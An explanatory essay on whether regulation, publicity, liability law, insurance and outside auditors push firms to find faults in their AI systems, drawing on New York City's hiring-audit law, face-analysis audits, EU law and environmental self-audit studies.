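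About one report in six used invented test data instead of records of real applicants. At least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores average about the same for every group, so this audit would have found almost no bias however unfair the real tool was. An employer could still post such an audit and appear to have complied.

The city caused part of the trouble by leaving so much to the auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains that the city's rules don't settle how auditors should get access to a tool, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. Employers usually rent the software from vendors, some of which resisted giving auditors the data. One auditor said it would be easy to pick applicants' records that gave excellent results. Another described a client that had no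 data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is roughly even.

Firms may learn something even from an audit they never publish. A few auditors said the law had got clients to gather the facts about their systems in one document, and had shown ordinary staff that they could have a say in how the firm used AI. One compared clients' reactions to bad results to the stages of grief, from denial to acceptance. But the law doesn't require an employer to repair a biased tool, and nobody has measured how many did so.

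### How well the city checked

New York also offers a rare measure of how well a regulator detects problems. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in 32 employers' published audits. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 possible problems. If all 17 were real, the department had caught about 6% of them.

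These were compliance problems, such as incomplete reports, and not necessarily cases of discrimination. They should have been easy to spot, because the documents were public and checking them didn't require understanding any software. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about these tools to the city's hotline, three-quarters never reached the department. Even a working hotline would do little about harm that applicants haven't noticed.

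In the economic models of audits, a firm's behaviour depends on the chance that the regulator will catch it. At 6%, the models would predict little effort from firms, which is what the students found. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), it now has a bigger budget, more staff, a new data analysis division and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. A sharp rise in the number of published audits now would be good evidence that weak enforcement, more than the law's wording, caused the poor results so far.

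### Publicity about face-analysis software

The best evidence that outside pressure can get faults repaired comes from a test of software that classifies faces as male or female. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of members of parliament from several countries. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the results to each company in December 2017 without naming the other two, and published them with all three names in February 2018.

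All three companies released new versions within about seven months of the warning. In August 2018, researchers repeated the test on the same photographs, which nobody had shared with the companies. The table gives the gap between each product's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

| Company | Gap in May 2017 (points) | Gap in August 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
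| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |

The researchers also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't covered, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women. These results suggest that the publicity caused the other companies' improvement, but they don't prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might have been improving too, from a worse starting point. The speed of the other companies' updates is stronger evidence, especially IBM's, which came 66 days after the companies received the results.

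However, the companies may have fixed little beyond what researchers had tested. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. Researchers had already publicly audited how well Microsoft's and Amazon's products guessed sex. On that task, the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, compared with 19.1 for Clarifai, which nobody had audited. But when the products guessed age, the gap was about 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon, and only 11 for Clarifai.

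Raji and colleagues suggest that outside audits may give companies a reason to improve only on the tasks that researchers publicly test. The results fit that idea, though age is harder to guess than sex, and Clarifai's gap is smaller partly because it did badly with everyone. If Raji and colleagues are right, publicity gets companies to fix only the specific faults that someone outside the company has thought to test for.

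None of this required an explanation. The researchers tested the products' outputs by sending them photographs and counting the mistakes, which they could do because anyone could buy access. Few people can test a lender's credit model this way. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes a case in which the organisation's cooperation helped. The Dutch student finance agency gave outside auditors data and documents after concerns about an algorithm it used. The auditors found that the algorithm discriminated, and affected students were able to obtain redress.

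### European law

The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the firms that use it to interpret its output. High-risk uses include hiring and deciding whether someone qualifies for a loan. When such a system contributes to a decision that seriously affects someone, that person also has a right to have the firm that made the decision explain its main elements and the system's role in it.

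It is too early to say whether these duties help anyone find faults. Those for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring.

Chung and colleagues worried in 2024 that such laws would produce box-ticking. They argued that the Act sets no measurable standard for transparency and that explanation methods often give incomplete or misleading results, so firms that fear legal trouble will spend heavily on explanations, even ones that don't make their systems safer. They considered the US credit rule more workable because it covers a single kind of decision and clearly states what is unacceptable. New York's law partly supports their view, since it too produced documents of little value. But that law had a precise numerical measure, so a clear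 measure isn't enough if firms can choose the data.

In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have put more pressure on firms through the courts. It would have let judges presume that a fault in an AI system had caused the victim's injury. For high-risk systems, a firm could have avoided this presumption by showing that the victim had reasonable access to the evidence and expertise needed to prove the case. This would have given firms a direct incentive to document their systems.

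The new Product Liability Directive remains in place and applies to products, including software, put on the market from 9 December 2026. A court can order the producer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, and the victim shows a defect is likely, the court must presume the product was defective. The producer can then try to prove that it wasn't.

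This presumption greatly changes how much a firm gains from understanding its own system. Suppose a patient sues the maker of diagnostic software for €1 million, and there is an 8% chance that the software is faulty. If the maker can explain how the software works, the patient wins 90% of the time if it is faulty and 5% of the time if it is sound, so the maker has an 11.8% chance of losing.

If the maker can't explain the software and there is no presumption, the patient wins 10% of the time. Being able to explain it would then cost the maker an average of €18,000 per claim. With the presumption, the patient might win 60% of the time against a maker that can't explain its software, so being able to explain it would save the maker €482,000. The probabilities are invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them much. Being able to explain the software would save the maker money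 as long as the chance of a fault was below about 65% with the presumption, or about 6% without it.

The maker gains from being able to defend sound software, and it might buy explanations that persuade judges without using them to look for faults. Still, a maker that expected to explain its software in court would have good reason to examine it before selling it.

The directive will do little about most hidden harm in lending, hiring and insurance because it does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses. An applicant wrongly refused a loan could not claim under it. It does cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so a patient whose tumour the software missed could claim.

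### Insurers

Some insurers have reacted to opaque AI by refusing to cover it. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. An executive at another insurer, Mosaic, told the newspaper that the outputs of large language models were too much of a "black box". Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026.

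An insurance exclusion could encourage care, since the firm would have to pay for any harm itself. But it treats a firm that has studied its system for years the same as one that has never examined it. To reward explainability, an insurer would have to charge less for systems the firm understands, and there is no good public evidence that insurers do this on any scale.

Insurers that do sell AI cover may rely on output testing instead. In May 2025, the Financial Times described policies from a start-up called Armilla, sold through Lloyd's of London, that pay for losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did at first. The insurer can check this without understanding how the tool works. But like monitoring after launch, such a policy misses faults that were there from the start, so it gives the firm no reason to look for them.

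### Outside auditors for AI developers

In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

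That order is a little worrying after New York, where auditors also started work before anyone had settled what a good audit was. The companies will choose their own auditors, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Wright and colleagues cite air pollution studies that found false data from both firms and their third-party auditors.

However, these auditors may get to see much more than a table of selection rates. Raji and colleagues argue that auditors should examine how a company builds and tests its products as well as the results. They cite studies from Australia and Malaysia in which companies paid more of their tax after tax auditors looked at their internal procedures as well as the documents they submitted. An auditor with similar access to an AI developer could ask which faults its staff had searched for, what they had found and what they had left alone.

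### What happened with environmental self-audits

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel have compared companies under strong and weak supervision of their pollution, a comparison nobody has yet made for AI companies. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Looking for these violations resembles looking for hidden faults in an AI system, because the company knows its own plant best and might prefer not to look.

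Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had publicly committed to self-policing. These plants were more likely to keep the commitment, and to comply better afterwards, when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. Plants with a poor record, and those that had committed under an explicit threat of punishment, were less likely to keep it.

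*Coerced Confessions* (2008), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that plants were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced enforcement and if the law gave them immunity for what they reported. The two findings are reasonably consistent. Frequent inspections make it likely that someone will find the problem anyway, so the company loses less by finding it first. A company that signs up only to escape punishment has little reason to continue once the threat has passed.

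A third study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that companies that reported their own violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. But companies that volunteered may already have been planning to improve. The researchers compared them statistically with similar plants, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The results probably apply to AI only in part. An inspector can measure what comes out of a chimney and compare it with a legal limit. A bank examiner has no comparable way to detect an unsuspected shortcut in a lender's AI system, so the prospect of a visit won't push the lender to look for one. The parallel is much closer for faults that regulators know how to test for, such as a difference in approval rates between men and women with similar records.

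### Who should see the information

It also matters who receives the information firms must disclose. In June 2026, Eli Talbert, a data scientist with US Special Operations Command, argued in The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* that telling regulators how a system works can have the opposite effect to telling the people it judges. Regulators can use the information to hold the firm to account, while the people being judged can use it to satisfy the system without changing what it is supposed to measure.

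His examples are credit scores and internet search. Once people understood roughly how these worked, businesses emerged that raised customers' credit scores without making the customers more likely to repay, and that moved websites up the rankings without improving the sites. He considers public disclosure risky when people have strong reasons to game the system, they can work out how, and the system measures something different from what it is meant to predict. In those cases he would give the details to regulators, auditors and approved researchers, who could study them in secure facilities like those the US Census Bureau runs. He accepts that people still need to know that an algorithm was involved, what kinds of information it used and how to challenge the result.

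Talbert's distinction is useful, but gaming can sometimes help the people a hidden fault hurts. If the insurer told its customers that handwritten receipts counted against them, honest claimants could ask their clinics for printed ones. Fraudsters could do the same, and the insurer would lose a signal it valued. But that signal was a shortcut that was causing wrongful refusals.

New York shows the danger of relying on the regulator alone. The department found one problem in 32 audits, and outsiders could show how much it and the auditors had missed only because the audits were public. Talbert would strengthen weak regulators with independent auditors and a duty on firms to report large differences between groups. That would help, but so would publishing results, which carries little risk of gaming. Applicants can learn from an impact ratio how a tool treats different groups, but not how to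 get a higher score.

### Understanding or paperwork

So far, outside pressure has mostly produced paperwork when the firm could decide whether the rule applied, which data to use and whether to publish. It led to repairs in face-analysis software, where independent researchers chose the test, named the companies and later retested their software. The pollution studies also suggest that it matters a lot whether someone outside the firm is likely to find the problem first.

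There is much less evidence that pressure makes firms understand their systems better. The face-analysis companies could have fixed their products by adding more varied photographs to the training data, without learning anything about how the models worked. Of these measures, only the credit rule seems to have changed which models firms choose, and the evidence for that comes from analysts' accounts.

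Hardly any of this research measures harm that firms found because of the pressure. Gerchick and colleagues counted audits, the Comptroller counted problems in those audits, and the face-analysis studies measured mistakes on a fixed set of photographs. None shows how many people avoided a wrongful refusal or a missed diagnosis. A regulator could get closer to an answer by planting faults, as researchers do in auditing games. It could give several auditors the same set of credit models, some sound and some with a hidden shortcut, and publish how many shortcuts each auditor found and how many false alarms each raised.
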